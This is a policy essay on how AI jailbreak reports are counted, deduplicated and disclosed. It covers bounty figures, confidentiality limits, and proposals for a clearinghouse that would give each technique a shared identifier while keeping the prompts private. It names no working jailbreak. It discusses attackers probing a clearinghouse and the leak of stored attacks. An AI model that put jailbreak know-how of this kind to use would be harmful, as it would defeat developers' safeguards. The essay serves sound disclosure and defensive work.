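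If a jailbreak were published, people would copy it and submit it again. Duplicate reports in a private channel are more likely to be independent discoveries, but only the programme's staff can see them.

Outsiders usually see totals after staff have sorted the reports. Brown and Jaycox write that Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in a year, and that about one in six led to a change. The remaining reports, well over 100, could have been duplicates, mistakes, out of scope or impossible to reproduce. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. This may be close to a count of distinct flaws if OpenAI paid once for each, but outsiders can't check which reports it linked as duplicates.

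Bounties give both the programme and the researcher a financial reason to distort the count. A programme saves a bounty if it calls a new jailbreak a duplicate, and a researcher may earn two by presenting one technique as two. If the reports were in a public tracker, a third person could read both and dispute how they were counted.

Confidentiality also prevents companies from linking duplicate reports with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has signed one developer's agreement may tell another developer about the same jailbreak. If not, the second developer will learn of it only when somebody else finds it. Each company would then have one report, and neither would know that both described the same technique unless they compared reports through the Forum.

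### Whether jailbreaks could have shared identifiers

Several proposals would send reports to a central organisation, which could also assign shared identifiers most easily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on how common jailbreaks are. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from six US universities released in July 2026, sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. CNAS would have US government agencies collect the reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from different developers.

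These tests would supply much of the information needed to link reports. But neither Barton-Cooper and Gleave nor CNAS explains how to decide which reports describe the same jailbreak, and frequency statistics depend on that decision. One solution would be to number each technique and list the affected models under it. A technique that works on ten models would then have one number and ten entries, and readers could count either techniques or entries.

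The main objection is that a useful public record might help attackers. The number alone would not help them, but researchers need a description of the technique to recognise their own finding in the list. Linux developers can discuss a bug in public and hold back the code that triggers it. This works less well for jailbreaks, because someone may be able to rebuild a simple trick from a one-sentence description.

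0DIN publishes a jailbreak only after judging that it no longer has much effect on mainstream models. This limits the harm from publication, but the public list omits the jailbreaks that still work, which are the ones researchers are most likely to rediscover. A technique that developers never block might never appear on the list.

A clearinghouse could instead compare the full prompts in private and publish only an identifying number, the dates, the severity and perhaps the affected models. Before doing more work, a researcher could send a short summary and ask whether it matched an existing number. 0DIN already answers such summaries within three business days, but only to say whether the finding is in scope and give the possible payment. The clearinghouse would have to limit who could ask, since an attacker could submit guesses to learn which techniques work. The identity checks that Barton-Cooper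 and Gleave propose for submitters would help.

If reports were compared privately, outsiders would still be unable to check whether they were linked correctly. Independent reviewers could sign a confidentiality agreement, examine a sample of merged and unmerged reports, and publish the error rates without the prompts. A breach is the larger risk, because the clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many companies' models and all of them could be exposed at once. For jailbreaks that reveal how to make biological weapons, this risk may justify deleting the harmful answers and storing only what is needed to recognise a repeat.
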